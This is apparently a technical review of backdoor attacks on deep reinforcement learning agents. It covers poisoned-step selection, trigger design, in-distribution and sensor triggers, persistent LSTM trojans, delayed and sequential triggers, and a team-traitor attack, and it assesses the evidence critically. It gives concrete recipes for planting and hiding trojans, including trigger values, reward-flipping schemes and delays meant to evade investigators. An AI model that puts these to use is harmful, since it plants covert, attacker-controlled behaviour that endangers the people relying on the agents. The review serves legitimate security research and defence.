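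SpecDRL, the attack in *Toward Subspace-Perturbed Trajectory-Aware Backdoor Attacks in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (ICML 2026), selects steps from finished episodes by two measures. One is the return-to-go, the total reward that the agent went on to collect after the step. The other is the temporal-difference error, or TD error, which is the gap between what the critic predicted and what happened one step later:

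TD error = rₜ + γV(sₜ₊₁) − V(sₜ)

If the critic values Start at 60 and Prosper at 100, a move from Start to Prosper has a TD error of 0 + 0.99 × 100 − 60 = 39. Once the critic has learned that Start is worth 99, the error is 0. A large TD error therefore means the critic still has much to learn from that step. Unlike the TD error, the return-to-go is high in Prosper even though the agent's choices there don't matter and the critic may already predict the outcome perfectly.

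SpecDRL also changes the reward rule. A poisoned reward also shifts the critic's value estimates for earlier states, which SleeperNets counters by correcting the preceding reward. SpecDRL sets its poisoned rewards so that the estimated value of each state stays within a tolerance ε of the expected reward plus the discounted value of the next state. It also limits how far the return of the whole episode can move.

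On 12 Atari games, SpecDRL reached nearly 100% attack success, planted the trojan faster and preserved normal play. The high success rate is weak evidence that its selection rule helps, since SleeperNets had already reached 100% on Atari games with randomly chosen steps. The faster learning is stronger evidence, but it could be partly due to SpecDRL's different trigger, which is hidden where the policy is least sensitive to changes.

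Other attacks use similar signals. Q-Incept favours steps where the agent's action was much better or worse than average. In CS-GBA, an attack on stored datasets, Zhao and colleagues poison samples with high TD errors because they consider those samples pivotal to how the value estimates converge. They argue that random poisoning is inefficient against offline algorithms that keep the agent close to the recorded data.

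### Stopping once the agent has learned the trojan

An attacker can also poison fewer steps than the budget allows by stopping whenever the attack success rate is 100% and starting again if the rate falls. Rathbun and colleagues call this annealing.

With this rule, SleeperNets' poisoning rate fell from a budget of 0.03% to 0.001% on Breakout, and from 0.005% to 0.0006% on Bitcoin trading. In a run of 80 million steps, 0.001% would be 800 poisoned steps, a third of the 2,400 at BadRL's rate, even though SleeperNets picked its steps at random and used a plain checkerboard trigger. The SleeperNets and BadRL rates come from different experiments, and SleeperNets could use larger rewards than BadRL and edit finished episodes.

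Rathbun and colleagues applied the same rule to TrojDRL and BadRL, but SleeperNets benefited most because it often reached 100% attack success early in training. It ended with the lowest poisoning rate on every task except Highway Merge, where BadRL's rate was very low because it seldom found a state to poison. A low poisoning rate can therefore mean that the attack succeeded quickly or that it hardly took place.

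Annealing is also consistent with TrojDRL's failure when all the poisoning came at the start of training. With annealing, if later training on clean screens weakens the trojan and the success rate falls below 100%, the attacker poisons a few more steps to restore it.

The attacker has to know the success rate, though. Rathbun and colleagues measure it by running the victim's current policy on a recorded episode with the trigger added. An intruder on the training machine could probably do this, but a simulator's developer usually couldn't. An inner-loop attacker could instead estimate the rate from how the agent responds to poisoned screens. The SleeperNets attacker can't, because the agent acts only on clean screens.

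In TooBadRL, the attacker waits until normal performance has stabilised before poisoning, so that the trojan interferes less with learning the task. By then, however, the agent explores less and may rarely try the target action. SleeperNets poisons from the first episode, and its poisoned policies' average return on Breakout and Bitcoin trading was no lower than a clean policy's.

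## What makes a good trigger for pixels and for low-dimensional states?

An attacker who has decided which steps to poison still needs a pattern to put on them, and it has to meet three requirements:

- The policy must be able to tell triggered states from ordinary ones, or it can't behave differently in them.
- The pattern must be rare or absent in normal play, or the policy will misbehave where the victim can see it.
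- The attacker must be able to produce the pattern once the policy is in use.

These requirements conflict. A pixel value that the game never draws is easy to learn and never appears by accident, but only someone who can edit the policy's input can produce it. An attacker can easily put a parked car in front of a camera, but the policy will also encounter parked cars by chance. *Backdoors in DRL* (Ashcraft, Staley and colleagues, 2025) makes the same point about the *BadNets* digits, whose precise pattern of bright pixels may be impossible to write by hand. Even a sticker on a traffic sign looks different from another angle or in other light.

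The theorems behind SleeperNets, Q-Incept and Daze assume that triggered states never occur naturally, since otherwise the same observation could require two different actions. Cui and colleagues make the same assumption to prove that a successful BadRL policy can exist, arguing that a clean game often can't generate a special mark such as a white patch. A trigger that rarely appears by chance does little harm to normal play, though. If 1% of ordinary visits to Start contain the trigger, a policy that responds to it loses 99 on each of those visits but only 1% of its return overall, which a victim would hardly notice. The return lost in normal play is roughly how often the trigger appears by chance times the loss from taking the target action there.

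### Patches on the screen

For TrojDRL, Kiourti and colleagues used a square of a single shade, chosen to be visible against the background, and put it only on the newest of the four frames in each state. The patch changes 9 of the network's 28,224 input values. They found that smaller patches needed more poisoning.

Rathbun and colleagues tested Daze with a six-by-six checkerboard, which covers four times the area of a three-by-three patch. The checkerboard should also stand out on both light and dark backgrounds because it contains both light and dark squares, whereas a plain square disappears against a background of its own shade.

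Because the policy's input stacks the last four frames, a patch painted on the game's own screen for one step stays in the input for four steps. If the attacker paints it only at step 100, it appears in the newest frame at step 100, moves back one frame at each step, and is gone at step 104. If each step covers four frames of a game that runs at 60 frames per second, those four steps last about a quarter of a second.

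TrojDRL's mask edits the finished stack of frames rather than the screen. If the game builds the next stack from its own clean frames, the patch affects only one decision. The network has separate weights for each position in the stack, so learning to respond to a patch in the newest frame doesn't necessarily teach it to respond to one in an older frame. An attacker who puts the patch on the screen itself also has to decide whether to change the rewards on the next three steps, while it remains in the stack. If those rewards stay normal, the agent may learn to ignore the patch in older frames.

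### Patterns tuned to the network

BadRL's attacker computes the trigger pattern instead of drawing it. The attacker starts with a random pattern, adds it to the chosen states, and compares two gradients, which give the directions in which the clean and altered states would push the network's weights. The attacker then adjusts the pattern to increase the mutual information between the gradients, a measure of how much one reveals about the other. Cui and colleagues argue that when the gradients align, ordinary training also reinforces the trojan instead of erasing it.

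They compared this method with a simpler one, which tunes the pattern until the current policy prefers the target action:

| Game | Attack success, gradient matching | Attack success, simpler tuning | Return lost with trigger, gradient matching | Return lost with trigger, simpler tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 100% | 100% | 100% | 59.3% |
| Breakout | 100% | 0.4% | 84.9% | 20.1% |
| Q\*bert | 100% | 100% | 75.9% | 58.1% |
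| Space Invaders | 100% | 89.7% | 76.1% | 49.7% |

The simpler method also reduced performance in normal play more. Its policies kept only 79.3% of a clean policy's return on Space Invaders, compared with 99.2% for the other method. Cui and colleagues explain that the simpler method assumes a fixed policy, but the policy changes with every update. A pattern that works on the current network may have no effect after further training.

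The paper describes the patterns as different for each state, but its pseudocode takes a single pattern and adds it to every chosen state, so it is unclear how much the patterns vary. In either case, the attacker needs a way to edit the policy's input after training, because a computed pattern of small pixel changes would probably be lost if it were printed and photographed.

A stack of four screens can be treated as one point in a space with 28,224 dimensions, and adding a pattern moves that point in some direction. SpecDRL, the attack in *Toward Subspace-Perturbed Trajectory-Aware Backdoor Attacks in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, keeps its trigger within the directions that least affect the policy's output. This makes the trigger hard to notice, but the policy has no existing reaction to it, so training has to create one. SpecDRL's success on Atari suggests that this is no great obstacle,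 at least for networks that read whole screens. However, if ordinary screens also vary little in those directions, a filter like the one in *ORAN-DEFEND*, which keeps only the main patterns of variation, would remove the trigger.

### States with no spare corner

CartPole's state consists of four numbers: the cart's position and velocity, and the pole's angle and angular velocity. All four matter to the task, so a trigger that changes any of them gives the policy false information and may also change which action is correct.

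Ma and colleagues mostly set one variable to a fixed value, often an extreme one. Their designs differ in how well they meet the requirement of rarity:

| Task | Variable | Trigger value | Target action | Does the value occur in normal play? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole | Cart position | −4.8 | Push right | No, the episode ends at 2.4 either side |
| CartPole | Cart velocity | 100 | Push right | No |
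| Pendulum | Sine of the angle | −1 | Full torque to the right | Yes, when the pendulum is horizontal on one side |
| Lunar Lander | Contact of one leg with the ground | 0 | Fire the right engine | Yes, for the whole descent |

The Lunar Lander trigger is the weakest of these. The contact reading is 0 until the leg touches the ground, so a policy that always responded to it would fire the right engine all the way down. The Pendulum trigger is less ambiguous than it looks, because the state includes both the sine and cosine of the angle, and their squares must add up to 1. If the real cosine is 0.8 and the attacker sets the sine to −1, the squares add up to 1.64. A network could learn to recognise this impossible combination even though each number is ordinary by itself.

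*Angel or Demon* (2026), a study of how techniques that keep networks adaptable affect trojans, interprets such triggers as tampered sensors. An attacker could interfere with the lander's force sensor, or with the motion sensor that measures the tilt of the Hopper robot's body, but would have to control the sensor while the robot is running. Rathbun and colleagues avoided this problem on MuJoCo by adding an extra number to the state to hold the trigger, but a real system may have no unused input.

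### Choosing the variable and its value

*TooBadRL* calculates the trigger instead of leaving the attacker to choose it by hand. Once normal performance has levelled off, the attacker uses Shapley values to find the state variable that most influences the policy, then searches for the value of that variable that best produces the target action.

Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a team's winnings according to what each member contributed. Here the members are the state variables, and the winnings are the change in the policy's output. For example, suppose a policy sees only a cart's position, a pole's angle and the pole's rotation rate. In one state it pushes right with probability 0.94. If an analyst replaces all three readings with their averages, the probability is 0.50. The other combinations give:

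| Readings that keep their real values | Probability of pushing right |
|---|---|
| None | 0.50 |
| Position | 0.52 |
| Angle | 0.62 |
| Rotation | 0.56 |
| Position and angle | 0.64 |
| Position and rotation | 0.58 |
| Angle and rotation | 0.92 |
| All three | 0.94 |

We then restore the real readings one at a time. The angle adds 0.12 if it comes before the rotation rate (0.62 − 0.50) and 0.36 if it comes after (0.92 − 0.56), because a tilt matters more when the pole is also falling. Whether the position has been restored doesn't change either figure. The angle comes before the rotation rate in three of the six possible orders, so its Shapley value is (3 × 0.12 + 3 × 0.36) / 6 = 0.24. The rotation rate's value is (3 × 0.06 + 3 × 0.30) / 6 = 0.18, and the position's is 0.02. The three values sum to the full change of 0.44.

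The attacker repeats this for many states and averages the absolute Shapley values. If the angle's value were 0.24 in one state and −0.30 in another, the plain average of −0.03 would hide its influence, but the average absolute value would be 0.27. With 24 variables, as in Bipedal Walker, each state has about 16.8 million combinations, so TooBadRL samples some of them and fits a linear formula whose coefficients approximate the Shapley values.

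To choose the trigger's value, the attacker holds the other variables at a typical state and starts the chosen one in the middle of its allowed range. The network's gradient shows whether raising or lowering the value would make the target action more likely, and the attacker moves it that way in small steps within the range. With continuous actions, the search instead reduces the distance between the policy's average action and the target action.

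This method finds a reading that already makes the policy do something like the target action. If the target is "push right", the search may settle on an angle where pushing right is the correct response. Part of the measured success could then come from the clean policy's behaviour, as in an adversarial example. Testing the optimised trigger on a cleanly trained policy would measure this effect. The search also needs the network's gradients. The paper's attacker supposedly doesn't know the network's structure, so the attacker would have to train a substitute network.

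The TooBadRL experiments cover nine tasks, from CartPole to PyBullet's Half Cheetah, and three algorithms: PPO, TRPO and A2C, the synchronous version of A3C. The attack was most reliable against PPO. On Hopper, its success rate was 98.3% with PPO, 78.3% with TRPO and 59.3% with A2C. On CartPole, it was 100% with PPO, 86.5% with TRPO and 74.3% with A2C.

The TooBadRL paper ranks attacks by the harmonic mean of normal performance and attack success. Averaged over the three algorithms, TooBadRL has the highest score on all nine tasks. Its lead over the best of five rivals is below 0.04 on eight of them, and on Hopper it scores 0.82 against 0.62. The small leads are weak evidence because some of the figures can't be right. A harmonic mean never exceeds the ordinary average, yet for A2C on Hopper the paper lists a score of 0.646 for a normal performance of 0.652 and a success rate of 0.593, which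 average 0.622.

Tests that change one part of the attack at a time are more informative. With PPO, choosing a variable at random often gave combined scores below 0.2 on tasks with many variables. Changing every variable gave 0.970 on Hopper, slightly less than the 0.983 from changing one. The choice of value mattered much more:

| Value of the chosen variable | Acrobot | Bipedal Walker | Pendulum | Hopper |
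|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient search | 0.999 | 0.980 | 0.971 | 0.983 |
| Highest value seen in normal play | 0.687 | 0.527 | 0.692 | 0.410 |
| Median value in normal play | 0.893 | 0.738 | 0.892 | 0.703 |
| Random value | 0.294 | 0.199 | 0.258 | 0.162 |

The median worked better than the highest value, which is surprising because a variable is often close to its median in normal play. Either the policies learned to detect unusual combinations of readings, or rarity matters less than the theorems suggest.

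The trigger's precision matters too. Adding random noise of up to 0.05 to the candidate value during the search lowered the combined scores to between 0.83 and 0.86, and noise of up to 0.10 left several near or below 0.2. The paper presents this as a guide to noisy deployments, but noise in the search differs from noise in a sensor, so the test gives little evidence of how the finished trigger would perform on a real robot.

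### Triggers made of ordinary things

Ashcraft and Karra (2021), in *Poisoning Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents with In-Distribution Triggers*, dropped the assumption that triggers never occur naturally. They call a trigger in-distribution if the unmodified environment could produce it. In Breakout, the trigger could be the ball reaching a particular place at a particular speed and angle. They expected such triggers to be harder to detect, because many detectors look for anomalies. *Mitigating Deep Reinforcement Learning Backdoors in the Neural Activation Space* (2024) adds that a defender screening observations for a trigger doesn't know what to look for.

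In one example, an agent in a grid world must reach a green square without stepping in lava. A river of lava with one gap crosses the grid. The trigger is a short extra line of lava that forms a cross or T with the river. When the agent sees this pattern during training, it is rewarded only for stepping into it. After 40 million frames of training, the agent reached the goal in 97 of 100 ordinary episodes and walked into the pattern in 94 of 100 episodes with the trigger.

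Ashcraft and colleagues later compared four environments. In three of them, the trigger is an arrangement the world could produce:

- **Randomized LavaWorld.** Ten lava squares fall at random on an 11-by-11 grid. The trigger is five of them in the shape of a plus sign, and the trojaned agent steps into it.
- **Colorful Memory.** The agent sees a key or a ball, walks down a corridor and must choose the matching object at the end. The trigger is a particular colouring of nine squares at the far end, and the trojaned agent picks the wrong object.
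- **Modified Safety Gymnasium.** A simulated car drives to a green circle and avoids a red one while blocks wander around. The trigger is two blocks at set angles and a set distance from the car, and the trojaned car drives to the red circle.

The fourth, plain LavaWorld, serves as a contrast. The agent receives a 7-by-7-by-3 block of whole numbers, which *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026) describes as running from 0 to 10. The trigger either multiplies every number by a constant or adds a constant, such as 50, to every number, and no real grid can produce the result.

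Some triggers are much more likely than others to appear by chance. With six possible colours, nine squares have about 10 million colourings, so a particular one almost never appears by chance. A trigger of three squares in the starting room has only 216 possible colourings. In Randomized LavaWorld, if lava can land on any of the 121 squares, a plus sign should appear in about one episode in 10,000. Ashcraft and colleagues also tried an arrow of three squares, and by the same calculation an arrow pointing in a particular direction should appear in about one episode in 30. If the agent responds to an arrow in any direction, an ordinary test would soon activate the backdoor.

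Rare patterns can still be hard to learn precisely. Poisoned Colorful Memory agents often misbehaved when the walls merely resembled the trigger. The researchers fixed this by giving the walls in half of the clean training environments the trigger's colours with a few squares changed, while keeping the rewards normal.

Across a larger set of training runs, they counted how many agents reached a 95% success rate:

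| Environment | Clean agents that learned the task | Trojaned agents that learned the task | Trojaned agents that learned the trojan |
|---|---|---|---|
| LavaWorld | 92.2% | 93.1% | 53.8% |
| Randomized LavaWorld | 100% | 83.9% | 13.4% |
| Colorful Memory | 50.0% | 86.1% | 67.2% |
| Modified Safety Gymnasium | 100% | 100% | 99.6% |

Ashcraft and colleagues conclude that in-distribution triggers can be harder to learn but remain a viable threat. The Randomized LavaWorld result, where about one agent in seven learned the trojan, supports this. The other rows don't fit a simple rule, because the impossible numbers in plain LavaWorld worked less often than the coloured walls or the blocks. The environments also differ in difficulty, network and algorithm, so the table doesn't isolate the effect of the trigger.

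All four used far more poisoning than the Atari attacks, with 20% of the parallel training environments triggered in the three grid worlds. TooBadRL included an in-distribution attack for comparison, which averaged 82.5% success on CartPole but only 1.0% on Hopper and 0.02% on Bipedal Walker, both continuous-control tasks.

The blocks in Safety Gymnasium also show that "in-distribution" is a matter of degree. Two wandering blocks could briefly match the trigger's angles, but they would almost never keep matching them while the car drives. Ashcraft and colleagues steered the blocks to follow the car during the attack. Their policies receive only the current observation, so they can't detect that the motion is unnatural, but a policy with memory or a person watching could.

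### When the attacker reaches only one sensor

If the trigger is an object in the scene, the attacker doesn't need to edit the input. In videos of Daze's intersection task, the robot begins to stop for another robot that is turning, then sees the trigger and drives into the other robot. However, a robot usually has several sensors, and the object may affect only one of them.

*When Backdoors Meet Partial Observability* studies a trigger for a TurtleBot3 robot whose policy combines an 84-by-84 camera image with 36 distances from a laser rangefinder. The trigger is a printed patch on the floor. During training, the patch covers 16 by 16 pixels in the lower part of the image, about 3.6% of its area, while the rangefinder readings, which the attacker can't alter, keep changing.

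In the paper, the attacker trains the policy on a family of patches instead of one. A diffusion model, a network that learns to turn random noise into images, generates a new patch for each poisoned step based on the current camera view. The attacker also varies each patch's size, perspective and brightness, and sometimes hides part of it. After training, the attacker prints one patch and lays it along the robot's route.

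On the real robot, replacing the generated patches with a single fixed one cut attack success from 83.5% to 43.4%, and leaving out the variations in appearance cut it to 56.7%. The robot still reached its normal goal in 86.0% and 88.5% of trials, respectively, compared with 89.1% for the full attack.

The paper attributes the first drop to the changing rangefinder readings, and argues that training on many patches makes the attack less sensitive to those readings. It states this as an inequality without proving it. A policy trained on one fixed patch also sees that patch with many different readings, so it isn't obvious why varying the patch would help. The diffusion model's patches may instead work better because the model trains partly on how well they produce the target behaviour, which tunes them to the network. The experiment changes both the variety of the patches and this tuning at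 once. The loss from removing the variations in appearance is easier to interpret, since a camera sees a printed patch at different sizes and in different light.

In *Planning Stealthy Backdoor Attacks in MDPs with Observation-Based Triggers* (Wei, Han and colleagues, 2025), the attacker publishes a policy that plays almost as well as the best one, then slightly changes how the world responds to its actions instead of showing it a visible pattern. For example, the attacker might put a motor a little out of step. No transition probability may change by more than a small amount d, so if d is 0.05, a move that normally succeeds 90% of the time must still succeed between 85% and 95% of the time. The attacker sees only part of the system's state and decides when to interfere from a limited memory of those observations. The policy doesn't need to recognise anything, because the attacker designs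 the policy and the disturbances together to do as much harm as possible.

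## Can the planted behaviour outlast the trigger?

Planted behaviour can continue after the trigger has gone if the policy has a memory, but most of the policies in the attacks described so far have none. A feed-forward network computes its action from the current input alone, so it returns to normal as soon as the trigger leaves that input. For example, if a patch appears on the screen for one step, an Atari agent whose input contains the last four frames is back to normal four steps later.

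The damage can outlast the trigger, because a fallen robot stays down and a lost life doesn't come back. An attacker can also keep the trigger in view. Ashcraft and Karra trained a feed-forward network on ten parallel copies of the Atari game Boxing. In two of them, they greyed out the top-left corner of the screen and reversed the sign of the reward. The trained policy averaged +52 in ordinary games and −60 in games with the grey corner. A feed-forward network can therefore learn two complete ways of playing, but it plays to lose only at steps where the trigger is present. If the corner cleared in the middle of a game, the policy would start trying to win again.

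### How an LSTM stores one bit

A recurrent network carries some numbers over from each step to the next. The best-known type is the LSTM (long short-term memory) network. Each of its units has a stored value c, called the cell state, and an output h that the rest of the network can read. At step t, the unit combines the new observation xₜ with the layer's previous outputs hₜ₋₁:

- Input gate: iₜ = σ(W₁xₜ + U₁hₜ₋₁ + b₁)
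- Forget gate: fₜ = σ(W₂xₜ + U₂hₜ₋₁ + b₂)
- Output gate: oₜ = σ(W₃xₜ + U₃hₜ₋₁ + b₃)
- Cell state: cₜ = fₜcₜ₋₁ + iₜ tanh(W₄xₜ + U₄hₜ₋₁ + b₄)
- Output: hₜ = oₜ tanh(cₜ)

Training sets the weights W, U and b. The sigmoid σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and tanh maps it to a value between −1 and 1. The forget gate controls how much of the old cell state remains, the input gate how much new information enters, and the output gate how much of the cell state passes to the rest of the network.

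Suppose a cell starts at 0 and its input gate stays near 0 on ordinary observations. When the trigger appears, the input gate opens to 1 and the tanh term is 1, so the cell state becomes 1. The trigger then disappears and the input gate closes. From then on, each step multiplies the cell state by the forget gate:

| Forget gate | Signal left after 10 steps | Signal left after 100 steps |
|---|---|---|
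| 0.9 | 35% | 0.003% |
| 0.99 | 90% | 37% |
| 0.999 | 99% | 90% |

A forget gate of 0.99 is not hard to reach, since the sigmoid gives 0.99 for an input of about 4.6 and 0.9 for about 2.2.

The signal doesn't have to fade, because the cell's output feeds back into its next update. Suppose the forget gate is 0.9, the input gate is 0.1, and the weights make the tanh term close to +1 when the cell state is positive and close to −1 when it is negative. A cell at +1 then stays at about 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 1 = 1, and a cell at −1 stays at about −1. The cell can therefore store one bit, "trigger seen" or "trigger not seen", for as long as the episode lasts.

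Training is not guaranteed to find such weights. Wang and colleagues used an LSTM for their BACKDOORL trojans in two-player games. They expected its memory of the trigger to fade within hundreds of steps, so they planted a policy that loses quickly.

### A grid with two destinations

*Design of intentional backdoors in sequential models*, by Yang and colleagues, was the first paper to demonstrate a persistent trojan in a policy. The agent starts at the bottom of a square grid and has to reach the top-right corner without stepping into a hole. The holes are placed at random in each episode, and the agent sees only the three-by-three block of squares around it. The attacker wants the agent to go to the top-left corner instead if a coloured patch has appeared in its view, even for one step.

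The attacker in this case either shares the trained policy on a website for models or trains agents for customers as a contractor. Both give full control over training. Yang and colleagues set up two versions of the grid:

- In the normal environment, the trigger never appears, and the right destination is the top-right corner.
- In the trojan environment, the trigger appears at one randomly chosen time step. From then on, the right destination is the top-left corner.

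The agent receives +1 for reaching the right destination, −1 for falling into a hole or going to the wrong destination, and 0 on every other step. This is a policy-level trojan because the attacker swaps the goal instead of rewarding a particular move.

Two episodes can have the same holes and put the agent on the same square at step 30, even though the trigger appeared at step 12 in only one of them. The agent sees the same thing at step 30 in both, but the rewards favour opposite corners, so it can do well in both only if it remembers whether the trigger appeared. Yang and colleagues describe this as a partly observed task, in which the agent never sees the element of the state that records whether the trigger has appeared.

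The researchers trained the agent with PPO and chose the environment for each episode at random. The probability of choosing the trojan environment was 0.5 − (P_T − P_N), where P_T and P_N are the agent's performance in the trojan and normal environments. If the agent scored 0.9 in the trojan environment and 0.6 in the normal one, the next episode would use the trojan environment with probability 0.2. The agent therefore trains more often in the environment where it is doing worse. When the two scores are equal, about half the episodes contain a trigger, a far larger share than in the Atari attacks. They also began with small, simple grids and made them harder as the agent improved.

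Trojaned agents took longer to learn than clean ones. Yang and colleagues compared one agent of each kind in detail, both with two LSTM layers of 64 and 32 units and trained on 17-by-17 grids with 30 holes. Over 1,000 trials without the trigger, one agent reached the right destination 94.8% of the time and the other 93.4%. Yang and colleagues call both of them the backdoor agent when reporting these figures. The clean agent is almost certainly the one with 94.8%, because they introduce it first and because the clean agent scored 95.2% and the trojaned one 93.7% on 19-by-19 grids with nearly the same density of holes. With 1,000 trials, a gap of 1.4 points could easily be chance.

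The researchers then tested the same two agents on grids of other sizes:

| Grid and number of holes | Clean agent, no trigger | Trojaned agent, no trigger | Trojaned agent, trigger shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 × 7, 7 holes | 92.8% | 94.6% | 54.9% |
| 11 × 11, 22 holes | 85.6% | 93.9% | 70.1% |
| 15 × 15, 15 holes | 98.6% | 95.9% | 97.6% |
| 19 × 19, 38 holes | 95.2% | 93.7% | 92.3% |
| 23 × 23, no holes | 100% | 0% | 100% |
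| 23 × 23, 23 holes | 99.4% | 88.5% | 99.3% |
| 23 × 23, 46 holes | 96.4% | 91.4% | 96.5% |
| 27 × 27, 27 holes | 99.8% | 79.5% | 99.6% |

On small grids the agent often fails to respond to the trigger. Yang and colleagues suggest that the cell states have not yet settled when the trigger appears. On large grids the agent nearly always goes to the attacker's corner when triggered, but it also increasingly goes there without the trigger. The 99.6% in the last row is weaker evidence of the trigger's effect than it looks, because the agent was already heading for the top-left corner in many episodes.

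### Where the network keeps the trigger

To find out how the agent remembers, the researchers ran both agents 350 times in each environment on 27-by-27 grids with 90 to 100 holes, always showing the trigger at step 12 in the trojan environment. They recorded every unit's cell state and output and found three patterns:

- **Impulse response.** The values change sharply when the trigger appears and soon return to their normal range.
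- **No response.** The values hardly change.
- **Step response.** The values move out of their normal range and stay out for a long time.

The clean agent's units showed either an impulse response or no response. The agent reacted to the unfamiliar patch but soon forgot it. Only the trojaned agent had units with a step response, which a cell with a forget gate near 1 would produce.

Yang and colleagues then changed the values of some of these units by hand while the agent was walking. The agent still avoided holes as well as before but changed its destination. The edits could send an agent that had seen no trigger to the attacker's corner, or an agent that had seen it to the user's. The network seems to store where the agent is going separately from how it gets there. Yang and colleagues saw something similar in other trojaned agents and suspect that an LSTM keeps this kind of long-term information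 in a few cells rather than spreading it over all of them.

This is stronger evidence than the recordings, which show only that the values change along with the behaviour. But the researchers don't report how many cells they edited or how often an edit worked, so it is hard to judge how cleanly the destination can be separated from the rest.

Based on this finding, they propose a defence that monitors the cell states during use and raises an alarm or resets the states if they drift into an abnormal range. They also expect that a clean agent would sometimes need a step response, for example to remember that it is making a long U-turn out of a dead end, so finding one would not prove that a policy contains a trojan.

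### Accidental activation

On the empty 23-by-23 grid, the trojaned agent walked to the attacker's corner in all 1,000 trials and never reached the user's destination, although no trigger appeared. An empty grid is the same in every trial, so these trials repeat a single failure. Each 100% score on the smaller empty grids likewise comes from one repeated route.

In the recordings, the units that store the destination jumped around step 24 to the values they normally take after a trigger. In another run, the agent had seen the trigger, but the same units dropped back at about step 20, and the agent went to the user's corner.

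Yang and colleagues attribute the agent's errors to its gates. They had not trained it on an empty grid of that size, and a long run of unfamiliar views might push the input gate open or the forget gate towards 0. In the one-bit example, an input gate that opens by accident to 0.6 would raise the cell state from 0 to as much as 0.6, which could affect the rest of the network as a trigger would. A forget gate that falls to 0.1 for a single step would erase 90% of the value stored by a real trigger. The results on 23-by-23 grids fit this account, since the agent did better as the density of holes came closer to that of its training grids. The researchers compare these accidental patterns to adversarial examples because they are sequences of ordinary views that change the agent's goal.

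These mistakes do more harm when the policy has memory. If a policy mistakes an ordinary observation for the trigger once in 1,000 steps, about 18% of 200-step episodes contain at least one mistake. A feed-forward policy misbehaves for one step each time, while a policy with a persistent trojan follows the attacker's goal for the rest of the episode.

An attacker can make the trojan harder to set off, but doing so has a drawback. Precision is the share of activations that a real trigger caused, and recall is the share of real triggers that activate the trojan. On the 27-by-27 grids, recall was 99.6%, but about 20% of ordinary episodes failed. In most of those failures, the agent probably walked to the wrong corner, since it rarely fell into holes when the trigger was shown. If an attacker showed the trigger in 100 of 10,000 episodes, about 100 activations would be real and about 2,000 accidental,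 a precision of about 5%. The user would notice the trojan long before it was much use to the attacker.

Yang and colleagues suggest heavily penalising the agent during training whenever it follows the hidden policy without a trigger. They expect this to raise precision and lower recall. They think a real attacker might accept the lower recall, because a missed trigger is one lost opportunity, whereas an accidental activation can expose the attack. They also suggest training on more varied grids, or adding "peephole" connections that let the gates read the cell state directly. They did not test any of these remedies.

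### Switching off and waiting

An attacker could plant two triggers, one that turns the hidden policy on and another that turns it off. In an LSTM, the second trigger would need to push the forget gate towards 0 for one step or write the opposite value into the cell. The agent would then misbehave only between the two triggers, and anyone who tested it afterwards would find a normal policy.

The hidden policy could also wait before acting. The agent would see the trigger, carry on as usual, and change its behaviour only when it had an important decision to make, which Yang and colleagues compare to the incubation period of a virus. The LSTM equations allow this because a cell can hold the value 1 while an output gate near 0 keeps that value from reaching the other units. When a later observation opens the gate, the cell's output jumps to tanh(1), or about 0.76. An investigator who looked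 at what the agent saw just before it went wrong would not find the trigger. The paper describes both ideas as threats and reports no experiment on either.

### Triggers spread over several steps

If a policy has memory, its trigger can also be a sequence. In *A Temporal-Pattern Backdoor Attack to Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Yu, Liu and colleagues (2022) defined triggers as conditions on several successive observations, none of which has to look unusual alone. *BehaviorGuard* calls such triggers sequential, and calls those that fit into a single observation instant. Yu, Liu and colleagues also gave the planted behaviour a set duration.

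The agent assigns computing jobs to ten virtual machines in a cloud, five suited to heavy calculation and five to jobs that mostly move data. It sees the type and size of the incoming job and the waiting times at nine of the machines, and earns more reward the sooner the job finishes. It uses a recurrent version of DQN with two LSTM layers.

One trigger consists of four numbers in a row, apparently the sizes of four successive jobs. Each must differ from another by an amount within a narrow range:

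- The second is between 2.6 and 3 below the first.
- The third is between 90 and 100 above the second.
- The fourth is between 12 and 25 below the third and between 70 and 79 above the first.

The sizes 160, 157.2, 252 and 234 meet all the conditions. Job sizes in the simulation average 200 with a standard deviation of 20, so each of these could turn up in normal traffic, but the combination almost never would. Any cloud customer could send such jobs, so the attacker doesn't need access to the agent's input once the policy is in use.

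During training, the attacker inserts these patterns and replaces the reward r with 1 − r for the next L steps, so a bad assignment that would normally earn 0.1 earns 0.9. Normal rewards lie between 0 and 1, so the altered ones do too and would pass a range check. After the L steps, the rewards return to normal, which teaches the agent to stop choosing bad assignments. The training algorithm samples sequences of consecutive steps from its memory, so the LSTM receives each pattern together with what follows it.

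Yu and colleagues tested four triggers of four to six steps, with attacks meant to last three to seven steps, at five rates of incoming jobs. Their persistence score compares the intended duration with the actual one, so an attack that should last seven steps but lasts six scores 1 − 1/7, or 86%. Averaged over the 20 combinations, the trigger lowered performance 97.8% of the time, the persistence score was 97.7%, and the trojaned agents kept 97.5% of a clean agent's performance. The paper's abstract appears to swap the first and last of these figures. A trigger with an if-then-else condition gave the weakest results and took the network longer to learn. Adding units or LSTM layers helped.

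An LSTM needs little memory to cover these durations. Even a forget gate of 0.9 leaves 48% of a signal after seven steps. The researchers kept both triggers and durations to ten steps or fewer in their main design because longer ones would need more units and more training. They extended one attack to 42 steps and report that the longer duration increased the damage. Over 42 steps, a gate of 0.9 would leave about 1% of the signal and a gate of 0.99 about 66%.

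The agent's rewards recovered quickly once the set duration had passed. But a second trigger soon after the first did more harm, because the queues from the first had not yet cleared.

### A traitor in a team

*BLAST* (Fang, Yan and colleagues, 2025) used the same idea against teams of agents. Its main tests were battles in the strategy game StarCraft, in which each agent controls one unit and has a GRU, a recurrent layer similar to an LSTM but with fewer gates. The trigger is an enemy unit moving in set directions for four or five steps while staying at set distances from one particular agent. A human opponent could do this with ordinary moves.

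The attacker starts with a trained team, freezes all but one of the agents, and retrains that one. In 2% to 5% of the training episodes, the enemy unit performs the dance. For the next 20 or 40 steps, depending on the map, a new reward replaces the normal one. It has two parts:

- One part is higher the closer the other agents' observations come to a recorded situation in which the team was doing as badly as possible.
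- The other part counts how many teammates choose a different next move because of what the trojaned agent just did. To find out, the attacker plays the step with the agent's normal move, rewinds the simulator and the agents' memories, and plays it again with the new move.

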